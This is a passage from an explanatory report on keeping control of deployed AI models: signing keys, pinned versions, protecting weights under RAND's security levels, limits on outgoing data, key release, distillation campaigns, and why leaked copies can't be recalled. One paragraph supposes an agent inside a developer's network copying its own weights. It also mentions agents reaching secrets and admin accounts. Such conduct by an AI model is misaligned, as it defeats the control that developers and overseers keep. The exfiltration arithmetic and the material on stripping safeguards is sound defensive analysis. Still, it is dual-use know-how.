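A signature can be trusted only if its key is protected. On 31 March 2026, an automated process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of a widely used code library. OpenAI disclosed that the process had access to a signing certificate. Attackers could have used the certificate to make fake OpenAI apps that devices would accept as genuine, according to Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026). A safer design would keep the key on a machine that receives finished files, signs them and never downloads outside code.

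An accurate provenance record can fail to reveal an attack. In May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a software project. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for provenance, explains that the packages' records named the correct repository and workflow because the attacker's code had run inside TanStack's real release process. The programming blog Adventures in Nodeland makes a similar point about the library in OpenAI's case. The attacker had taken over the maintainer's logged-in session, so a provenance record would have named the right person. After an attack, such records still help staff trace which other releases came from the same process.

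In remote attestation, a machine's hardware computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it with a key built into the chip. The operator compares this fingerprint with the approved one before sending the machine any work, and can also require a match before releasing the keys that decrypt the weights. The fingerprint covers only what the designers included, so a machine could pass with approved code and an unapproved prompt if the prompt loads later. It is also taken as the software loads, so it wouldn't show whether an attacker later exploited a flaw in the approved software.

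None of this evidence would have stopped the GPT-4o update. OpenAI meant to release that model, and a perfect signature would have confirmed it.

### Versions that stay behind

Even a successful update or rollback may leave some users on another version. A company that has tested its payment agent thoroughly won't want the model to change suddenly, so it may "pin" a version by requesting it by its exact name. If that version turns out to be faulty, rolling back the default doesn't help the company. The developer has to disable the pinned version or redirect its traffic, and either could break the company's product. The contract should therefore give each version an end date and allow emergency replacement.

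Pinning a model also keeps less constant than customers may expect. The Claude Code changes altered the tool's behaviour while the models stayed the same, and a developer can also change the filters or routing around a pinned model. In an emergency, this lets the developer block a dangerous kind of request without forcing customers to switch to new weights.

Cloud platforms add further delays. From 5 August 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and completed the rollout to its own platform and Google's Vertex AI by 16 September, and to Amazon's Bedrock by 18 September. Separate platforms can also limit how far a mistake spreads. A different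 fault, which put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, never reached the third-party platforms. A rollback plan needs a completion date for each platform, and the operator shouldn't declare success until the rollback has finished on all of them.

Users may also switch models without choosing to. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during the routing fault had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages tended to go there too. ChatGPT deliberately moves paying users who exhaust their GPT-6 allowance to GPT-6 Luna, so the October update reached them as well. An application might similarly fall back to an older model when its usual one is unavailable, so if the developer disables a faulty version, the application could switch to one with worse flaws or to another supplier's model.

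To find every place where an old version still runs, an operator can search for its name and fingerprint wherever copies tend to remain.

| Place | How to look |
|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Have every inference engine report the fingerprint of what it has loaded, and investigate busy accelerators that report nothing |
| Cloud platforms | Get the same report from each cloud company, for every region |
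| Pinned customers | Search the request logs for the version's exact name |
| Fallback rules | Block the usual model in a test and see which one answers |
| Programs on users' machines | Count requests by program version |
| Static and on-device copies | Check the delivery records, then ask the customers |

Operators can easily forget the programs on users' machines. Anthropic delivered its Claude Code fixes in numbered releases, so a copy that hadn't updated would still have had the bug.

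The logs have to go back far enough to include rare uses of the old version. A search of the past month may miss a customer's agent that pays some suppliers only at the end of each quarter. Before removing the old version permanently, the operator can announce a ten-minute test and refuse all requests for that version while it runs. Each refused request identifies a customer or program that still depends on the old version, and the operator can restore service until they have switched.

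## Keeping the weights from being copied

A developer can search for old versions of its model because it knows who received them, but it has no delivery record for a stolen copy. None of the controls described so far work on a stolen copy either, because it runs on the thief's accelerators, needs no login from the developer and never receives an update.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than making one. Today's usual benchmark for securing weights comes from a report by RAND (2024), a US research organisation. The report quotes estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would also need the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, but might be able to infer it from the weights. By the time the report was published, at least one leading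 model had leaked and could not be recalled.

### Who could make a copy

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts disagreed about the more exotic methods, such as reading secrets from a machine's stray emissions, but largely agreed that insiders are a serious risk. An employee may sell the weights, or an outsider may take over an employee's laptop and look like an insider to every system the laptop connects to.

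A cloud company that hosts the model already has the weights, so it could copy them without breaking in. Its staff are insiders whom the developer didn't hire and can't dismiss. The developer has to rely on the contract and on the company's security. A customer in a static deployment is in the same position as the hosting company.

The model itself could also make a copy. An agent working inside the developer's network resembles an employee, since it has some access already and may find more. Agents that can reach stored secrets and administrator accounts, as OpenAI's did in July, might find a route to the weights as well. (Whether a copied model could then keep itself running is a separate matter.)

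### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist, or a hacker who attacks thousands of companies at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | A capable group for which this company is a low priority |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A disgruntled employee or an industrial spy |
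| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | An intelligence service that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states, for a top-priority target | A dedicated team that tailors its research to one company |

RAND built the levels by asking experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation. If an attacker scored above 1 for a method, the matching level includes defences against that method. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for everyone below the state-backed groups, so only SL4 and SL5 need specific defences against them.

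Each score is for a single attempt, and a valuable model will attract many. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 64%. RAND also warns that its list probably understates the threat from states. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

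The levels describe human attackers, so a developer has to decide which level fits its own models. SL3 seems closest because it covers insiders, but a model with critical cyber capabilities, running as hundreds of cooperating agents, might be more like the organisations in SL4.

### What developers have reached, and how anyone would know

When RAND wrote, companies' safety frameworks often named the attackers a model should be secure against, but didn't yet include concrete plans for the security measures. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights from the research organisation FAR.AI, said the security level companies had actually reached wasn't "publicly stated anywhere" and could only estimate it. The speaker added that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops. A company that allows this hasn't met SL2, which requires weights to stay on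 servers.

The Frontier Model Forum's account of its members' safeguards leaves out organisational security. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of defences would help an attacker. But a company can have outsiders test its defences without making those defences public. SL2 requires external reviews. SL3 calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code. The team tests what an insider could do and focuses on the weights and the login systems.

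A company that claims a level should therefore be able to say who tested it, when, how much the testers could see, and which systems the claim covers. RAND considers five places where weights need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and copies on customers' premises. If a company met SL3 in its public service but only SL1 in its research cluster, a thief would target the research cluster.

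OpenAI's July incident was an unplanned test of a research environment. RAND's lowest security level includes giving each account the least access it needs and restricting the sharing of accounts. OpenAI's shared package-service credential met neither requirement. This weakness matters for the weights because an intruder usually starts with a neighbouring system and works towards the target, though it doesn't show how well OpenAI guarded the weights themselves.

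### Fewer copies and fewer people

Weights are easier to guard than the ideas behind them, because nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers and few people ever need the whole file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the know-how that improves AI systems, and points out that someone can reveal some of it in a brief conversation.

The developer should start by counting its copies, because a thief can steal whichever one is least protected. Besides the version in service, there may be saved copies from training, old versions kept for rollback, test copies, and copies at each cloud platform. RAND recommends that companies monitor these copies from security level 2 (SL2) and store them centrally on dedicated machines from SL3. The developer can't delete every old version, because it needs one for rollback, but it can keep that version in the same guarded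 storage as the new one.

Under SL3, most staff use software that lets them run or adjust the model but not copy its weights. Any further access requires approval from several people.

Suppose 100 people can each copy the weights without anyone else's help, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of selling them or losing control of an account. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is about 9.5%. If copying requires two people, at least two would have to do so, and the chance of that is about 0.5%. With ten people instead of 100, the chances fall to about 1% and less than 0.01%, respectively.

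A two-person rule gives less protection than it would if each person's risk of being compromised were independent of the other's. A spy who has recruited one employee will look for a second, and one phishing campaign can capture two accounts. The second person may also approve requests out of habit. It helps if the approver works in another team and has to see a written reason for the request.

Encrypting the weights on disk (encryption at rest) makes a stolen drive useless as long as the key is kept elsewhere. It doesn't stop someone who has taken over a server running the model, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing partly addresses this by having the processor isolate and encrypt the model's working memory, so that other software on the machine can't read it, including the owner's management software. It is therefore one of the few measures that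 protect weights from a hosting partner. RAND placed it in SL4 with the qualification "when available".

### Limiting what can leave

A frontier model's weights are a very large file, while the text the model produces is small. A developer can therefore make the weights harder to copy by capping how much data the machines that hold them can send out.

A model with one trillion parameters (the learned numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, or 8,000 gigabits. Copying it out over a 1 Gbit/s connection takes about 2.2 hours. If the machines can send out only 10 GB a day, copying it takes 100 days.

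The cap of 10 GB a day still allows about 2.5 billion tokens of output, since a billion tokens is about 4 GB of text. That would be plenty for a research cluster or a small service, provided the thief's traffic and the users' replies count against the same cap.

Compression and multiple sites weaken the limit. A thief who accepts a somewhat worse model can store each parameter in half a byte. If ten sites hold the weights and each has its own 10 GB allowance, the thief can take a different tenth of the file from each.

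| Conditions | Time to copy the whole model |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s, no cap | 2.2 hours |
| 10 GB a day | 100 days |
| 10 GB a day, file compressed to half its size | 50 days |
| 10 GB a day at each of ten sites | 10 days |
| Ten sites and compression | 5 days |

A cap on outgoing data protects popular services less because their normal traffic is so large. A service that produces 100 billion tokens a day sends out about 400 GB of text, so the weights are only as large as two and a half days of normal output. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of that traffic would need 250 days to copy them, or 25 days at 10%. Images and video take far more space than text, so a cap high enough to allow them might not slow a thief at all. The developer can set a separate cap for each kind of output, but it also has to monitor the total across all sites.

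A cap mainly gives staff time to notice the theft. About eight weeks passed between the first warning about OpenAI's agents in late May and the full response on 20 July. A thief who copied 10 GB a day unnoticed for that long would have 560 GB, a little over half the file, and probably no working model. If the file were compressed to half its size, the thief would have finished in the seventh or eighth week. Replacing the model regularly also helps, because pieces of two versions may not work together, but a thief who can reach the rollback copy could keep copying the old version.

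The cap also needs an exception, since the developer has to move the whole terabyte whenever it sends a new version to another data centre. A thief would most want to use that route, so it should carry only encrypted files to a short list of destinations, and two people should approve each transfer. RAND's SL4 puts the limit in hardware, so that an intruder who controls the server's software can't raise it. SL4 also bans devices near the storage, because copying the weights to a pocket-sized 1 TB drive would bypass the network limit.

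### Keeping the key to a copy elsewhere

Some customers need the weights on their own machines. The developer can send them encrypted weights and provide the key only after checking the customer's machine through remote attestation. This arrangement is called key release.

1. The developer delivers the encrypted weights, which the customer can store but not run.
2. The customer's machine starts the approved serving software in a protected area of the processor. The chip signs the software's fingerprint, together with a fresh random number from the developer so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
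3. The developer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint is on its approved list.
4. It sends the key, itself encrypted so that only the protected area can read it.
5. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model. The key comes with a lease, and the software has to erase the key and the decrypted weights when the lease runs out, unless the developer has renewed it.

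The developer can stop the model by refusing the next renewal, restrict it to approved machines, or change it by releasing keys only for a newer version. This restores much of the control that a static deployment gives up. The developer still can't undo anything the model has done, and it doesn't automatically see how the customer uses the model, though the approved software could report some of that use.

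The length of the lease sets the stop latency. A customer that wants to keep working through a 24-hour loss of contact needs a lease of at least 24 hours, and the model can then run for up to 24 hours after the developer decides to stop it. With a shorter lease, as with a short-lived token, the customer's service fails soon after the developer's key server does. A customer with no outside connection can't renew a lease over the network.

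Key release also depends on several things the developer doesn't control. If someone obtained the chip maker's signing keys, they could make an ordinary machine look like a protected one. A flaw in the approved software could expose the weights while its fingerprint stayed correct. The software needs a clock the customer can't turn back, or the lease might never end. The customer also has the machine in its own building and can take as long as it likes to open the chip or measure its power use. Breaking through hardware protection is among RAND's 38 attack methods, so the arrangement protects better against an honest customer losing the file than against a state trying to steal it.

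This is a more robust version of the licence lock that Shevlane distrusted, because a customer who edits the software changes its fingerprint and gets no key. It is also the kind of remote switch that the Pentagon feared Anthropic had. A customer that rejects such a switch would have to hold the key itself. The weights would then be protected from outside thieves, but the developer would have no power over the customer.

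Before relying on key release for a frontier model, a developer should confirm that it works at full size, on many accelerators at once. Every accelerator and the links between them must be inside the protected area, since a single unprotected chip could expose its share of the weights. The developer should also refuse a renewal during the test and check that the model stops.

### Distillation

None of these measures prevents a competitor from asking the model questions and training another model on the answers. Developers openly use this technique, called distillation, to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum also describes it as a possible safety measure, since a small model trained only on medical answers might never learn about weapons.

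In 2026 the dispute was over distillation without permission. In February OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. That month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing the same to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger totals, which are listed in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

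| Anthropic's announcement | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Weeks to months |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Weeks to months |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Weeks to months |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
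| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June to July |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they can't be added together. Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax were the other three companies in the September report.

These numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported limits on chip exports to China. In its February post, Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, payment methods and data attached to the requests, which in some cases matched the public profiles of senior staff. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the accounts attributed to Alibaba all used the same fixed prompt. That is good evidence of a single coordinated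 effort, though only Anthropic can see the underlying records.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the accusations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared, so the agencies either had later versions in mind or got the dates wrong.

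#### The replies

The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. In September, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba didn't immediately respond, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

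China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of a double standard, because American developers have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US suppresses Chinese companies on this pretext, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

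Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, made a similar defence after the June accusation, calling it a "kick away the ladder" tactic. Chen and Zhang (2026) quote him in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The ministry is right that the technique is common. But Anthropic's complaint is mainly about false accounts, broken terms of service and access from a country where it doesn't sell Claude, and the ministry's reply doesn't address these.

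#### How much ability the copying transfers

Nobody outside the accused companies can say precisely how much they gained from distillation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat research, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said the company couldn't quantify them exactly, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The US agencies assert that distillation significantly shortens development and lowers its cost, but they give no figures for either.

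A good way to measure how much a model gained from Claude's answers would be to train it twice, once with them and once without, and compare the results. Only the accused companies could do this with their own models. Anthropic could approximate it by distilling Claude into an open-weight model with a similar number of exchanges. Klein told NDTV Profit that Anthropic has seen improvements from distilling its own models, so the method works, but we still don't know how much of Qwen's or Kimi's ability came from Claude.

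The effect also depends on what the copier collects. A model learns what to produce from final answers and can learn how to reach them from written reasoning, which is why several of the campaigns tried to collect the reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that its own model could learn from the scores. Other exchanges can produce practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

Someone who steals a model's weights immediately gets all of its abilities, including any that no one has thought to look for. Someone who distils the model gets an imperfect copy of the abilities they sampled, and needs their own model and the computing power to train it. In both cases, the original developer has no control over the result. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards, which is plausible, although a company that distils a model can add safeguards of its own.

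#### Why the usual limits don't catch it

If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 1,000 tokens of output, the whole campaign would come to about 600 GB of text over three months, or 6.6 GB a day. That daily volume would fit under the 10 GB cap in the earlier example, and all of it would be output the service is meant to send.

RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how many requests one credential can make. Anthropic counted more than 3,500 accounts in the Alibaba campaign, or roughly 470 exchanges per account per day. An agent doing a long coding job for an honest customer could make as many. A limit well below that would hurt such customers, and the copier could respond by opening more accounts. Anthropic found one reseller network running over 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation with ordinary customers' requests.

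According to Anthropic, Moonshot made the traffic even harder to recognise by forwarding nearly 300,000 of its own customers' questions to Claude in ten days, and presented the answers as Kimi's. Because real people had written the questions, they would have looked much like normal use.

Detection has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. Anthropic has built classifiers for this, shares its findings with other developers and cloud companies, and has tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that copiers most often exploited. Early detection has a limited effect on a determined copier. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Copiers also keep the answers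 they have already collected when their accounts are closed.

The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. According to the same advisory, copiers already test for this. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer would also be paying for worse answers without knowing it. A developer that tries this should reserve it for accounts with strong evidence against them, though it could usually close those accounts instead.

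Stronger defences on a model can help. Infobae reports that Zhipu first targeted Claude Fable's cyber abilities, found its protections harder to bypass, and switched to the older Opus 4.6. But such defences don't always work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. If an ability would be dangerous in anyone else's model, it is safer to offer it only to customers whose identity the developer has checked.

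## What can be done once copies exist

Once a model's weights are outside its developer's control, the developer can make copies harder to find but can't get them all back. It can ask websites to remove the file, ask holders to delete it and offer a corrected version, but each of these depends on other people's cooperation. The strongest limit on people who hold a copy is the hardware they need to run it.

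### Who gets a later fix

Of the five powers, the developer loses the ability to see, stop and undo, and can still only set licence terms and offer a new version. A leak is slightly worse than publication, because most people holding a leaked copy never agreed to any terms.

In September 2026 it emerged that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic hosts the model, so it could detect the misuse, ban the accounts and report them. If those people had run an open model on their own computers, its developer would probably never have known and would have had no accounts to ban.

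Once copies of a model exist, its developer can publish a correction, but each company running a copy has to apply it. Suppose a company downloads an open model and retrains it to read invoices for its payment agent. The developer then discovers that hidden text in an invoice can make the model alter an account number, and publishes corrected weights. The company has to hear about the correction, download it, repeat its own training on the new weights and test the agent again. If 10,000 companies use the model this way and 70% of them do all this, 3,000 faulty agents stay in service, and attackers now know from the published correction what to try on them.

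The developer can't list the versions that need fixing. Public repositories hold millions of models, and Toh and Jain point out that a substantial share derive from a fairly small number of original releases. People retrain a model, merge it with another, compress it and upload the result, which others then modify. Someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards will also not install better ones.

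### Takedowns, and what became of the copies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. The evidence about recalling copies therefore comes from models whose developers distributed the first copies themselves.

#### LLaMA, 2023

Meta offered its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The largest had 65 billion parameters. A week later someone posted a link to the whole set on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that anyone could now easily get the model through various torrents. Torrent users download pieces of a file directly from one another, so the owner has no central server to shut down.

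Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, which Meta could ask to remove them. Vice reported that the company was filing takedown requests and that one user's repository had gone offline. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned people not to upload the weights. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) alleged that most of the copies GitHub users had made of one repository infringed its rights as much as the original did. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. This was about as effective as a takedown can be, but it did not affect the torrents or the files already on people's disks.

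#### WizardLM-2, 2024

A team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. The team told users that it had forgotten a required toxicity test and would re-release the model after completing it. By then, several people had downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

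One of those uploads kept the withdrawn model available for years. In July 2026, the Hugging Face user alpindale's page, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, still offered the 141-billion-parameter version and listed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Automated systems may account for many of these, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people use the model.

Companies had copies too. OctoAI, which runs models for other businesses, had just deployed WizardLM-2 when Microsoft withdrew it, and its account of the withdrawal still invited readers to try the model. OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep swapping in better variants, so a search for copies by name would have missed it.

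#### VibeVoice and Gemma, 2025

Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech generator, on 25 August 2025. On 5 September Microsoft (2025) announced that it had removed the code after finding that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft also took down the largest set of weights, but *vibevoice-models*, a mirror of the collection, traces its copy to one that a user uploaded at about the same time, on 4 September.

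The mirror's description claims that Microsoft's protections against misuse survive in the copy because they are part of the weights. It lists a spoken disclaimer, an inaudible watermark and a log of requests. A model could conceivably learn to produce the disclaimer and the watermark, but weights can't log requests. Logging requires serving software, and whoever runs the copy chooses that software.

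Google's withdrawal of Gemma that autumn was narrower. OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025) records that Google removed the model from AI Studio, its site for trying out models, after Gemma generated false allegations of sexual misconduct against Marsha Blackburn, a US senator. Developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Google also publishes Gemma's weights, so removing the model from AI Studio did not affect copies on other people's machines. A company that says it has "pulled" a model may have closed a website, removed a download or, very rarely, recovered copies, so it is worth checking which.

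### The arithmetic of recall

Suppose *n* people hold a copy and each deletes it with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them delete is *r*ⁿ, so the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − *r*ⁿ. With 500 holders, each 99% likely to delete, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 99.3%, and on average five copies remain.

| Chance that each holder deletes | 10 holders | 100 holders | 500 holders |
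|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

The table shows the probability that at least one copy survives. For the developer to be 95% sure of removing all 500 copies, each holder must be 99.99% likely to delete theirs, which no group of strangers will achieve. Ten research laboratories under contract might manage 99.9% each, so a recall has a real chance of working when the holders are few and the developer knows who they are. Even then, the developer has to rely on the holders' word that they deleted their copies, and one of them may have forgotten a backup.

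Holders don't always decide independently, which can make it easier to delete every copy. If one platform hosts 403 of the 500 copies and deletes them all with a single decision, the outcome depends on 98 decisions, the platform's and those of the other 97 holders. If each decision has a 99% chance of leading to deletion, the chance that at least one copy survives falls from 99.3% to about 63%. If one authority could make all 500 holders delete at once, and succeeded 99% of the time, that chance would be 1%. A developer should therefore begin with whoever controls the most copies.

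Holders can also act together against the recall. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes an archive whose members keep copies so that public models outlast the sites that host them. *r* is zero for a holder determined never to delete, and one such holder makes survival certain, whatever the other 499 do.

The formula also treats *n* as fixed and known, but anyone with a copy can make another during the recall, and news of a recall gives people a reason to. Microsoft's users made copies within a few hours.

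### What it takes to run a copy

The memory a copy needs depends on how many parameters the model has and how precisely the file stores each one. Developers often use 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Compressing to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of that size, usually with some loss of quality.

| Model | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | 80 GB accelerators needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 40 GB | 10 GB | None; a laptop with 16 GB of memory can hold it |
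| Largest LLaMA, 65 billion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB | 1 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B, 141 billion | 282 GB | 70.5 GB | 1, with little room to spare |
| 1.6 trillion parameters | 3,200 GB | 800 GB | 10 |

These requirements cover only the weights. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and servers commonly hold eight accelerators, so in practice the largest model in the table would take two servers.

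The hardware needed to run a large model is an obstacle for most individuals, but an organisation with some money can rent it. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, ten cost $720 a day. A patient user can manage with less hardware by keeping most of the weights on a disk and loading them as the model needs them. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If that fraction comes to 40 GB and the disk reads 5 GB a second, the model produces a token every eight seconds, or about 450 an hour. That is too slow for an agent with a long task, but someone who badly wants one answer might wait overnight for it.

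Retraining the model takes more memory than running it. A common method that adjusts every parameter needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need 25.6 TB, or 320 accelerators with 80 GB each. Other methods need less because they train only a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged, which is how researchers could undo Llama 2-Chat's safety training for so little money.

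The obstacle offers less protection than these figures suggest, because only one person or team has to overcome it. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers of an open model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and release the result, which ordinary users can then download without having the team's skills. Those users still need enough memory to run it, so a stripped model that fits on a laptop spreads much further than one that needs two servers.

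#### Cloud customers and chips

Most people who need ten accelerators will rent them, so a cloud company may be able to stop a dangerous copy. Unlike the developer, it can switch off the machines the copy runs on. It could also check customers' identities before renting out large amounts of computing power, refuse those it can't identify, and close accounts when someone reports misuse.

Cloud companies would struggle to know which customers to check. They know who pays, how many accelerators each customer uses and for how long. They don't normally know which weights a customer has loaded, and many customers would leave if they started looking. Ten accelerators is also an ordinary order, so checking everyone who rents that many would include many honest businesses. Comparing files against the fingerprint of a stolen model would catch an exact copy, but not one that somebody had retrained or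 compressed.

Customers may also give false identities, as Anthropic says the companies distilling Claude did. Most providers would have to check identities, or customers with something to hide would go to one that didn't. I expect identity checks to be most useful after an attack, when investigators want to know who was renting the machines.

Limits on the supply of chips act more slowly. An accelerator that someone already owns keeps working for years, and a buyer who needs ten can probably find ten second-hand. A shortage does restrict scale, however. With 1,000 accelerators, a group could run 100 copies of the 1.6-trillion-parameter model at once, and with 100 it could run ten. This restriction matters much more if the danger comes from running many agents in parallel, as in the Hugging Face incident, than if a single good answer would be enough to cause the harm. Chip limits also affect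 everyone in the country where they apply, including hospitals and universities that have nothing to do with the leaked model.

### Platforms and licences

When the developer can no longer intervene, Tse and colleagues see the sites that distribute models and the companies that deploy them as the main remaining means of control. The sites can remove models modified for harmful purposes, and they could ask who is downloading the most capable ones. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal significantly hinders many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere.

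I think takedowns are worth doing even though they don't recover any copies, because many people who would download a stripped model from a familiar website won't go looking for a torrent. But platforms need to block new uploads as well as delete old ones, and they have to recognise a model that has been renamed and altered. Researchers have developed ways to infer which original a model descends from and to watermark the weights, but Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat both with some effort. They also point to work on mapping public repositories into a searchable atlas, which would help a platform find the descendants of a model it had decided to remove.

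A takedown also has to reach platforms in more than one country. Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese site ModelScope all distribute models, and a company that persuades one of them to remove a model may not persuade the others.

Whether a developer can demand the removal of copies or only ask for it depends largely on the licence. LLaMA's licence allowed only approved, non-commercial use, so Meta could call the copies unauthorised. Microsoft released WizardLM-2 8x22B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files and can't be revoked from people who keep to its terms. It released the VibeVoice weights under the permissive MIT licence, which the VibeVoice mirror relies on, so people were allowed to rehost both models. A developer that wants any legal basis for withdrawing published weights later has to write it into the licence before release.

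Even a restrictive licence becomes less effective as copies spread. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that people who modify a model and upload it again don't reliably carry over the original restrictions, so the next user may not know they existed. To enforce a licence, the developer also has to find out who is breaking it, which is hard when the model runs on a private machine.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

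Once copies of the weights are out, the remaining protection is whatever the developer built into them beforehand. According to Tse and colleagues, a few steps of retraining are often enough to undo current methods for making a model refuse harmful requests or forget dangerous knowledge. Retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best "unlearning" methods, which suggests that they had hidden the knowledge instead of erasing it. Honest users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they retrain it on common, harmless data.

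Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data works considerably better. A model can't be made to recall something it never learned, so anyone who wants the ability has to teach it from scratch. Bengio and colleagues report that leaving the material out can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added after training. They warn that the model may also lose some useful abilities, whereas Tse and colleagues cite studies that found no loss on unrelated tasks. These claims are compatible, since removing texts about dangerous viruses may well make a model worse at virology but shouldn't make it worse at accounting.

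Even if a developer filters information out of the training data, a user can supply it in a prompt or let the model search for documents, and a capable model may be able to use what it reads. Researchers also don't know in detail which training texts produce which abilities, so a developer can't be sure it has removed the right texts.

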